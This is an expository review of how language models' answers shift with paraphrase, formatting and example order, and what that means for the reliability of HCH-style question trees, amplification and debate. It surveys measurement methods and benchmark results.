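# Prompt sensitivity of language models and the reliability of question trees built from model calls

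## Trees of model calls and the human trees they replace

A question tree is a procedure for answering a question that is too large for one person to answer alone. Someone splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to another person, and works out an answer from the replies. Whoever receives a smaller question can split it again. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, became interested in these trees because they might let people supervise AI on work that no single person could check. Nobody can hire thousands of people for every question, so in practice language models answer some or all of the questions in a tree. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. The response can change when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. This tendency, called prompt sensitivity, affects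 how reliable a tree of model calls is.

### Humans consulting HCH

The best-known ideal of a question tree is HCH. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the process. Christiano offered HCH as his best way at the time to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

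*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The original question, "Which design is better?", is the root of the tree. Hugh reads it and asks three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks each one carries. A separate copy of Hugh takes each subquestion. The copy with the cost question might ask about construction and maintenance, and the copy with the construction question might look up what similar projects cost and reply. A question that someone answers without asking more questions is a leaf. Each question, together with whoever answers it, is a node.

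Suppose Hugh learns from the answers to his questions that the first design would serve more people, that the second is cheaper, and that the first needs a tunnel that could run over budget. He still has to combine these answers into one verdict, and the way he does so is the aggregation rule. Here it involves value judgments, such as how much money an extra thousand passengers are worth. Other trees don't need value judgments. To find out whether White can win from a given chess position, Hugh can ask whether each of White's possible moves leads to a win, and a single "yes" means that White can win.

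Readers of the original post asked how the process ends. It never ends if Hugh always passes his question on unchanged. One commenter replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split up only the ones he can't. Christiano accepted that when the chain of questions never ends, HCH has no unique definition, even for one fixed person.

Versions that people could run need a limit. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that worked on splitting up cognitive tasks, gives each person 15 minutes and the whole tree a fixed number of calls. HCH has no bound on the number of calls. The later "strong" version of HCH also lets a person send follow-up messages to the copies they have already consulted. Ought acknowledges that the basic scheme is fragile, because a mistake by the person at the top ruins the answer, and a mistake lower down can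 also ruin it if the people who use the result aren't careful.

### Amplification and debate

HCH is an ideal and doesn't come with a method for building it. The paper that gives the transit example proposes one, called iterated amplification. The method starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X, which at first answers at random. H can ask copies of X subquestions before answering, and Christiano and colleagues call the combined system Amplifyᴴ(X). The method trains X to give, on its own, the answers that H gives with X's help.

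Four processes run in parallel. In the first, H takes a question Q, asks a fixed number of subquestions in turn, reads X's replies and gives a final answer A, while the system records every step. In the second, another model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and what final answer H would give. In the third, H′ takes H's place and, with X answering the subquestions, produces many question-and-answer pairs. In the fourth, X learns from these pairs to answer each question directly. Early on, X can copy only the simple answers that H could give unaided. Once X has learned those, H and X together can answer slightly harder questions, X learns the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

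H′ is the first point at which a model replaces the person. This saves a lot of labour, since H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. In the experiments this took tens of thousands of examples, whereas learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions. However, no people took part, and a hand-written algorithm played H on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The questions were short strings of symbols from a small fixed vocabulary, and there was in effect only one way to write each, so the experiments couldn't show what happens to a tree when the wording of its questions varies.

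Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model would produce HCH, given infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real training falls well short of these conditions. Hubinger also notes that the model can stand in for the person on a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident.

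Debate is another way to use the same kind of tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind.

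All the points and counterpoints about Alaska and Bali would form a tree far too big to show anyone. The debate follows one path through it, down to a claim that the judge can check. If both debaters are strong, each had an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point, so the outcome of one path is evidence about the whole tree. This argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question (the formal guarantees need further conditions on the judge). They also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it decide most debates. The verdict in those debates would then be a model call with the transcript as its prompt.

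### Imitating a person, or using the model's own judgment

A model can replace Hugh in two different senses, which are easy to confuse because the tree looks the same in both.

One way for a model to replace a person is to imitate them, trying to produce what that particular person would have said. H′ and the stand-in judge in debate both work this way. Christiano also defined a version of HCH in which every node is an algorithm's prediction of what the person would say after consulting the system. An imitator succeeds if it matches the person, so one can test it by giving both the same text and comparing their responses, as Irving and colleagues suggest for their judge.

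The other approach is to let the model use its own judgment, as a developer does by sending each subquestion to an off-the-shelf model and asking for the best answer. No particular person's reply counts as the right one. The tree may well become more capable, because the model may know more about tunnelling costs than Hugh does, but we can no longer claim that it shows what Hugh would conclude on reflection.

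The distinction changes what a wording effect means. People respond to wording too, so if Hugh would say yes to one phrasing of a question and no to another, a perfect imitation of Hugh will do the same, and the fault, if it is one, is Hugh's. If a model uses its own judgment, its inconsistency can't be attributed to Hugh, and when it gives different answers to two phrasings of a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong.

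Actual proposals often mix the two. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, warns against reading his programme as repeated imitation. Each new model starts out by imitation, but most of the safety case rests on further training that rewards the model for actions its overseers approve of. A model trained this way is not a copy of one person or wholly independent of people, so it's not obvious which standard should apply to it.

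### One question, many strings

Suppose that someone wants HCH as a definition, so that "what Hugh would think on reflection" has a precise meaning. It then has to deliver one verdict per question. An earlier post by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, is more explicit than the HCH post about what a node takes in, and the detail matters here. A question is a computer file of at most one gigabyte. A person spends a few days on it and writes an answer file, and along the way may call a function J, which reads any question file and immediately writes an answer. Write R[J] for the function that pairs each question file with the answer the person ends up writing when J is available. J represents the person's considered judgment if

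J = R[J],

that is, if the answers J supplies are the very answers the person would reach with J's help. The person and the surroundings stay fixed throughout, as if the same few days began again for each question.

Two files, q₁ and q₂, can contain the same question in different words. The equation requires J(q₁) and J(q₂) each to match what the person writes after reading the corresponding file, but it doesn't relate the two judgments to each other. A person whose answer depends on phrasing can therefore satisfy the equation exactly and still have two different considered judgments on one question.

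Someone with several days and unlimited help could check whether rewording the question would change the answer. Christiano is optimistic about the definition largely because of this kind of self-scrutiny. But he compares the situation to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if a correcting step removes more errors than it adds, and a check against rewording is itself text that someone could misread. Fixing the wording of the root question also helps little, because the nodes write the subquestions themselves. A commenter on the HCH post observed that in a long mathematical proof, the same lemma might come up thousands of times in different branches. Those branches might not all phrase it the same way.

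Measuring how likely a model is to fail in this way requires a rule for when two prompts count as the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) say that a change preserves meaning if it leaves the expected correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. They tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 under this rule, and both still reacted to such changes, so the problem isn't limited to the small models of a few years ago. The rule suits exam questions, which have an answer key. It fits the root of the transit tree less well, because "Which design is better?" has no key and someone has to judge whether two versions ask the same thing.

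Much of the evidence concerns three kinds of change to the prompt, the simplest of which is paraphrase. "Which of the two designs costs less in total?" and "Of the two designs, which has the lower total cost?" have the same answer, so a model that picks a different design for each wording is responding to something besides cost.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts without changing the words. They started from layouts such as one with a field labelled "Passage:", two vertical bars, and a field labelled "Answer:". An equivalent layout might put the labels in capitals, replace the colons with dashes, or separate the fields differently. A human reader would hardly notice these changes, but the models they tested often did noticeably better with one layout than with another.

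The last kind is example order. Many prompts contain few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed before the new one to show the model what to do. Sclar and colleagues build their prompts from an instruction, several examples with answers, and the new item in the same layout with its answer left blank. The prompt for a cost node in the transit tree could include four past comparisons as examples, which can be arranged in 24 orders without changing the question. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that changing only the order could move results from nearly the best of the day to random guessing, and that a good order for one model didn't carry over to another. A prompt's author also chooses which examples to include, and *Order Matters* (2025) describes controlled experiments that separate the effect of that choice from the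 effect of order.

Differences in wording mostly come from the nodes, because each node writes its own subquestions, so the wording can vary from branch to branch. The designer usually sets the layout and example order once, in a template that every node uses. A template that happens to work badly can therefore cause errors in many answers at once, including answers that were meant to check each other.

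## How to measure whether an answer depends on wording

Suppose a developer wants a language model to answer the cost question in the transit tree, and worries that the phrasing might decide the answer. Getting different replies to two phrasings would be only weak evidence of this. The phrasings may not have asked quite the same thing, or the model might have changed its answer even if it had received the same text twice. The replies might also agree in substance and differ only in wording. A careful procedure can rule out each of these explanations, and studies that skip a step can get the size of the effect badly wrong.

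### Making a fair comparison

The developer first chooses which wording changes to test, and these should resemble the ones the tree will produce. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question, with a hint each time, such as to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone. They threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. Nodes might vary their subquestions in similar ways. Romanou and colleagues also test typos, by default with a one-in-two chance for each word, which is more like careless human typing than like a subquestion written by a model. The developer should also settle the list of changes before seeing any results, because anyone who tries enough phrasings will eventually find a bad one.

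The next step is to check that the changes preserve meaning. Faghih and colleagues used two automatic filters. One model checked that the paraphrase asked the same thing as the original, and another checked that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filters in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Even a few bad paraphrases matter a lot when the model is strong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across all the wordings for 3.1% of questions. When the paraphrases also had to pass a check by GPT-5, the figure fell to 2.0%. For GPT-4.1-mini it fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, and for the weaker Llama-3 8B only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faghih and colleagues correctly conclude that stricter filtering leaves their overall findings intact, but it removed a third to a half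 of the apparent sensitivity for these two GPT models. Some of that drop may be because the stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question.

Then the developer sends the unchanged prompt again. Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt should produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied even on hosted services that should have been deterministic. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that model judges changed 3% to 9% of their verdicts on one set of questions when given identical prompts at temperature zero.

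In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that rerun noise, which comes from answering the same question again, usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, it was typically more than twice as large. Wang recommends averaging over several runs to make comparisons between models more precise. A node that makes a single call doesn't benefit from this averaging, so for a tree, rerun noise is worth reporting as well as reducing.

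In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them, but it also changed its answer on 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence. Without that baseline, the 14.9% would look like gender bias. A paraphrase is the right baseline for measuring the effect of gender, but measuring the effect of wording requires rerunning the same prompt, because some of the answers in the 14.1% would probably have changed without any new wording.

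Finally, the developer scores the replies by meaning and keeps the results for each question. Scoring by meaning takes care, because a common score based on word overlap gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

### Four measures

Imagine 100 questions and two prompts, A and B, that ask each question in different words. The model does equally well with both:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
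|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong under A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% under each prompt, but 20 questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model therefore looks insensitive to wording if one compares accuracy, but not if one counts the questions that changed.

The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy across prompts. Write Yᵢⱼ = 1 if the model answers question i correctly under prompt j, and 0 if it doesn't. With N questions and n prompts,

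Aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢⱼ, and spread = standard deviation of A₁, …, Aₙ.

Both accuracies in the table are 0.80, so the spread is zero. Spread is the right measure for checking whether a published benchmark score depends on the prompt, but it can't detect changes in individual answers that cancel out.

The share of questions answered alike under all prompts does detect them:

U = (1/N) × (number of questions i for which Yᵢ₁ = Yᵢ₂ = … = Yᵢₙ).

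Here U is 80%. Adding prompts can lower U but never raise it, so a figure from 12 prompts isn't comparable with a figure from two. Another approach is to compare the answers themselves instead of their correctness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does this for multiple-choice questions and finds that only a minority of models consistently pick the same option under every paraphrase. Several of the most consistent models were also inaccurate. A model that always picked the first option would score perfectly on U if the options stayed in place, so U is only informative alongside accuracy.

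Romanou and colleagues split the variance of correctness into two parts in *Brittlebench*:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | question]) + E[Var(Y | question)].

The first term, item difficulty, is the variance that arises because some questions are reliably harder for the model than others. The second, the prompt effect, is the variance within a question when its wording changes. If pᵢ is the share of prompts under which the model gets question i right, item difficulty is the variance of pᵢ and the prompt effect is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In the table, pᵢ is 1 for 70 questions, ½ for 20 and 0 for 10. The total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, the prompt effect is 0.20 × ¼ = 0.05, and item difficulty is the other 0.11. Brittlebench's brittleness score is the prompt effect's share of the total, here 31%.

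That score also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so a more reliable model can get a worse brittleness score. Suppose a better model gets 90 questions right under both prompts and the other 10 right under only one, five under each. Its accuracy is 95% and half as many answers change, but the prompt effect is now 0.025 out of 0.0475, which raises the share to 53%. A developer who wants to know how often a node will change its answer should therefore look at the prompt effect itself.

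The full derivation in *Brittlebench* has a third term for variation between runs, which Romanou and colleagues assume is negligible. They ran each prompt once, so their estimate of the prompt effect includes any variation between runs, and they describe that estimate as an upper bound.

The excess flip rate removes this noise by subtraction. Lukassen and colleagues define the consistency rate, CR, as the share of verdicts that stay the same when the original prompt goes out again. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay the same after the change. Then

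E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

The first bracket is the flip rate and the second is the rerun noise. In the table, RR is 0.80. If five of the 100 results had changed on a rerun of prompt A, CR would be 0.95 and E would be 0.15.

E tends to underestimate the effect of wording. Suppose a new wording alone would change a share q of yes-or-no verdicts, and chance alone would change a share r. A verdict changed by both returns to its original value, so if the two act independently, the observed flip rate is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. Subtracting r gives E = q(1 − 2r). In Lukassen and colleagues' example, the new wording alone would change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance alone would change 10. Together, chance reverses two of the 20 and changes eight of the other 80, so 26 verdicts differ from the originals. E is therefore 0.16, while the true effect is 0.20. E never overstates the effect as long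 as chance changes as many verdicts under the new wording as on a rerun.

A permutation test checks whether the excess could be due to chance. For each question, a program randomly picks which of the answers to count as the rerun, then recalculates the excess, E. It repeats this 10,000 times. If the shuffled answers often produce an excess as large as the real one, the test doesn't show that the change in wording has an effect.

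Flip rates miss changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. As Yang and colleagues point out, if the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, nothing flips because the answer is still "yes". They prefer to compare the probabilities directly. This would make sense for a tree whose nodes pass probabilities upwards, because the parent would receive the lower probability even though the answer hadn't changed.

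### How scoring can create prompt sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a strong case in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity isn't real. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four of the models were small open ones, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the question text stayed the same, but the templates differed in their instructions, option labels and required answer format. One template included an instruction to write "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended in "Response:".

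Many benchmarks score multiple-choice answers by log-likelihood. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and take the most probable option as its answer, without reading a written reply. This can be unreliable when the template encourages the model to begin with something else, such as "I have chosen". Hua and colleagues scored the open models this way, then had each model write a reply and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether it matched the correct answer.

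On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged across templates from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, as its average correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

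Hua and colleagues have good evidence that the judge wasn't hiding real differences by being too lenient. Results were nearly identical with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Three students marked 3,600 answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge, although less so for questions about stories, where it's harder to say whether a short answer is right. On the MATH benchmark, results were about as stable when a conventional program that recognises equivalent expressions marked the answers, so the benefit comes from recognising correct answers and doesn't require a model. The standard deviation also fell for the older Llama 2, from 0.14 to 0.02, so the improvement isn't only due to newer models being more robust.

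The one weaker result was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the ranking correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Even so, the paper argues convincingly that large accuracy swings are suspect when they come from log-likelihood scoring or rigid answer matching.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

For trees, however, the most important numbers in the paper come from the students' marks. Hua and colleagues sampled 50 questions from each benchmark and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-2's answers were either all right or all wrong on only 52% of the questions. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%. They call this agreement high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

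Whether one agrees depends on what the answers are for. In a comparison of benchmark scores, gains on some questions can offset losses on others, but a wrong answer at one node of a question tree isn't offset by right answers elsewhere. If the construction-cost node gives Hugh a wrong figure, it doesn't help him that another phrasing would have corrected an answer in a different tree.

The 52% is also hard to interpret directly, because 12 templates have many chances to disagree. On any mixed question, at least 11 of the 66 possible pairs of templates disagree, which is the count when one template differs from the rest. Since 48% of questions are mixed, two templates picked at random disagree on at least 8% of questions (48% ÷ 6). Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 here, so two random templates disagree on at most (1 − 0.67)/2, or about 16%, of questions. The same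 calculation for all six benchmarks gives a range of roughly 4% to 9%. These figures are lower than 48% and 27%, but well above the half a percentage point that Gemma-2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge might suggest.

These figures are also rough. With only 50 questions, the 52% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature zero) and didn't report reruns, so some of the disagreement may come from variation between runs of the same prompt. On the other hand, they mostly left the wording of the questions alone, whereas the wording of subquestions also varies in a tree.

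Faghih and colleagues did vary the questions, and found a case much like the table above. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a small model called Qwen3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original questions as by majority vote across the different wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. This comparison may understate the effect of wording, because a majority vote hides replies that differ from most of the others. On 39% of the questions, at least two wordings led to different results.

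Some of those changes were to or from "not attempted", which counted as a separate result. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, an even smaller Qwen3 model answered essentially nothing correctly, yet 9% of its results still changed, evidently between wrong answers and no answer. Such changes don't affect accuracy, but they can affect a question tree, because a parent node can try asking another way if it gets no answer but may accept a wrong one.

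Scoring by correctness also hides changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the tunnel in the transit example would cost $600 million, and a model's estimate is $400 million under one phrasing and $900 million under another. Both answers are wrong, so they are scored the same under U and the prompt effect is zero. But Hugh might choose the first design if given the lower figure and the second if given the higher one. A developer testing a node therefore needs to compare the answers with each other, as well as check whether they're right.

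## How far answers change with paraphrase, formatting and example order

How much accuracy a model loses when its prompt changes depends heavily on the kind of change. Recent models mostly lose little accuracy from a clean paraphrase, but more from noisy text or an unlucky choice of layout.

### Early findings

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the problem back to 2021 in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. That year, Zhao and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt, such as different labels for the answers, could shift performance by up to 30%, and Lu and colleagues showed that performance depended heavily on the order of the examples. Sclar and colleagues later reported gaps of up to 76 percentage points between layouts of the same prompt. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues studied paraphrases of the instructions and called on researchers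 to test models with many prompts instead of one.

According to Romanou and colleagues, a common response to prompt sensitivity was to assume that it would disappear in larger models. Few people had tested this, because most studies used small open models.

### Noise, padding and paraphrase

Brittlebench tests that assumption. Romanou and colleagues took six multiple-choice benchmarks and changed the questions in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. Word-level noise includes typos, stray spaces, split or merged words, and missing small words such as "of". Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question. The last group contains three kinds of paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o.

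The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
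| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level noise hurt every model by a similar amount, with little difference by size. In a model tree, it's most likely to enter through a root question that a person typed in a hurry, or through a badly scanned document that a leaf has to read. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level noise cut Qwen 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, which then wouldn't run. A node could similarly spread noise through the tree by copying a garbled phrase into its subquestions.

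Paraphrase was much less harmful, except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to answer than those written by people, because models tend to standardise the language. This makes the result a poor guide to how models handle human phrasing. It is less of a problem for question trees built from model calls, because models write the subquestions too.

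GPT-5's results need some caution. With minimal reasoning, it answered only 74.0% of the unchanged questions correctly, while Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model, answered 75.7% correctly. Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's accuracy by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. One of the ten was adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Such similar losses from very different changes suggest that something else about those runs may have lowered the scores, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. GPT-5's loss from paraphrase also varied a lot between benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

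Solved examples, which a node's template may contain, didn't reliably make models less sensitive to paraphrase. Four of the six open models lost more points on paraphrased questions when the prompt included examples. Without examples, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher on paraphrased questions than on the originals, but with examples it scored up to 4.25 points lower.

Many answers can change even when average accuracy falls only slightly. Changes to the prompt accounted for more than 25% of the variance in correctness for the two commercial models, and for about half in most of the open ones. The 25% figure gives a rough estimate of how often answers switch between right and wrong. If a model gets a question right under a share p of the prompts, two prompts picked at random give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance due to the prompt on that question.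 Claude's accuracy across all the prompts averaged about 77%, so its total variance is at most 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. A quarter of that is 0.045, so whether Claude gets a question right would differ between two random prompts about 9% of the time.

This estimate covers noisy prompts as well as clean ones, so the rate for paraphrase alone is probably lower. It also includes variation between reruns of the same prompt, which can't be separated out because Brittlebench used single runs. That variation affects this estimate much more than it affects the average losses in the table.

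Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning in writing before answering makes Claude Opus 4.5 less sensitive to three kinds of word-level noise in questions. Reasoning raised accuracy, but the average loss from noise only fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The noise may affect the reasoning too, since GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the question was noisy.

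The same three kinds of noise lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, nearly twice as much as in the reasoning experiment. One important difference is that only the reasoning experiment left out every question for which a program couldn't find the answer in the model's reply. Some of the loss in the main results may therefore come from replies in the wrong format, which is a scoring problem more than a failure to understand the question.

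### Questions without an answer key

Wording might have more influence on questions that require the model to weigh competing considerations, like the root of the transit tree. The same concern applies to alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves and what it prioritizes.

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, asked five models 200 opinion questions. Each question had five paraphrases that people had checked, and the models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed more with the phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning design matter more than size. That may be right, but five models from different companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to separate these causes.

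The clearest negative result comes from newer models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between helping a person or animal who was at little risk and saving an object that was about to be damaged. In one case, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must decide which to bring under cover first. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased all 285 prompts, and 262 paraphrases remained after two other models checked that each one kept the meaning and all the constraints.

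Four models answered both versions of each prompt four times. The share of answers that put the person or animal first went from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM 5.3 Flash, from 16.7% to 15.7% for Kimi K3, and from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev 1.13. None of these changes was statistically reliable. Li and colleagues also found no reliable change in the share of prompts on which a model made this choice at least once in four tries.

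This is good evidence that the paraphrases didn't shift the first three models far in one direction. The evidence is weak for Jev, because the 95% interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. It's also only indirect evidence about whether individual answers changed. For example, the share of prompts with at least one such choice was 40.08% for GLM under both wordings, but these may have been different prompts.

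The experiment also found large variation between reruns of the same prompt. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each chose both options at least once in four tries on more than a third of the original prompts. The models ran at temperature 1 on their lowest reasoning settings. If a tree used one of these models in the same way, rerunning a question might change a node's verdict more often than paraphrasing it would.

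The wording of the answers that a parent node receives may matter too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started from conversations in which a model had already stated, correctly, that the object faced the greater risk. One model, dots3-note-prev, then saved the object first 97% of the time. This fell to 91% when they paraphrased its earlier statements and to 82% when they removed the comparison of risks. Paraphrasing therefore had more than a third of the effect of removing the comparison. This is only suggestive, because the paper gives no interval for the paraphrase effect, and the same kind of edit barely changed Qwen3.5 27B's choices.

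### Formatting

Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates solved examples in the prompt, such as a comma or a line break, and tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. A larger model wasn't steadier on a test of common sense, where the gap was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version.

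GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 46 points on MMLU. It scored 79% when the separator was "@" and 33% when it was "?". That gap depends on the single worst of 30 separators. GPT-4o's average was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and most of the other separators must have worked reasonably well. Line breaks, which many designers would pick anyway, were among the best choices overall. Some of the gap may also come from scoring, as Hua and colleagues found for other templates.

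Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust and raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU by 14 points. This suggests that the models were sensitive to the separator partly because they had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began. A separator with its own meaning, such as a question mark, could make that harder.

The effect of padding in Brittlebench also depended on the character used. Quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by 16 points, or by 27 when the prompt contained examples. Spaces did not lower its accuracy when the prompt had no examples. Claude's accuracy rose slightly with spaces or line breaks. Across all 15 changes, a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A designer who replaces the model should therefore test the template again, especially if every node uses it.

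### The order of examples and options

The early results on example order came from prompts with only a few examples. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) gave long-context models hundreds of examples, and according to Su and colleagues, order then mattered much less. This is encouraging for a designer who has hundreds of solved cases, but a template with four past cost comparisons is still the kind of prompt in which the early studies found large effects. Su and colleagues also found that models still reacted to the separator as the number of examples grew.

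Order can also matter within the question. "Which costs less, the first design or the second?" has to mention one design before the other. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on comparisons such as which of two rivers is longer. The researchers asked each question in both orders and separately asked for the numbers, such as each river's length.

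The models' own numbers gave the right comparison much more often than their direct answers did. To find out what was influencing the answers, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions in which the order of mention, the fame of each item, its association with words like "longest" and the correctness of the model's own numbers varied independently. For each cue, they divided a model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when it didn't.

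Order of mention was the strongest of the three superficial cues in every model. For Qwen3 1.7B, the ratio was almost 2. If a model is right half the time overall, a ratio of 2 means it's right about 67% of the time in one order and 33% in the other. Larger models used their own numbers more, but order still influenced them.

Written reasoning helped much more here than it did with noisy text, because it led models of all sizes to use the numbers they knew. This may be because writing out the two lengths brings the relevant facts into the answer, whereas writing about a misspelt question doesn't necessarily correct it. The study didn't include the largest commercial models, so it's unclear how strong the order effect is for them.

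### Why the same meaning can produce different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on what happens inside the model. A language model turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and revises them in a series of layers. It uses the last result to give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and p the probability of the correct answer. If the two states are close together, then approximately

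log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g, the gradient, measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the state. The size of the difference is therefore at most

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

the strength of the response times the distance between the states. If this product were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give the correct answer nearly the same probability.

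Liu and Chu compare this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Language models instead moved prompts with the same meaning further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between such prompts grew from nearly zero to about 70. The gradient shrank in later layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose.

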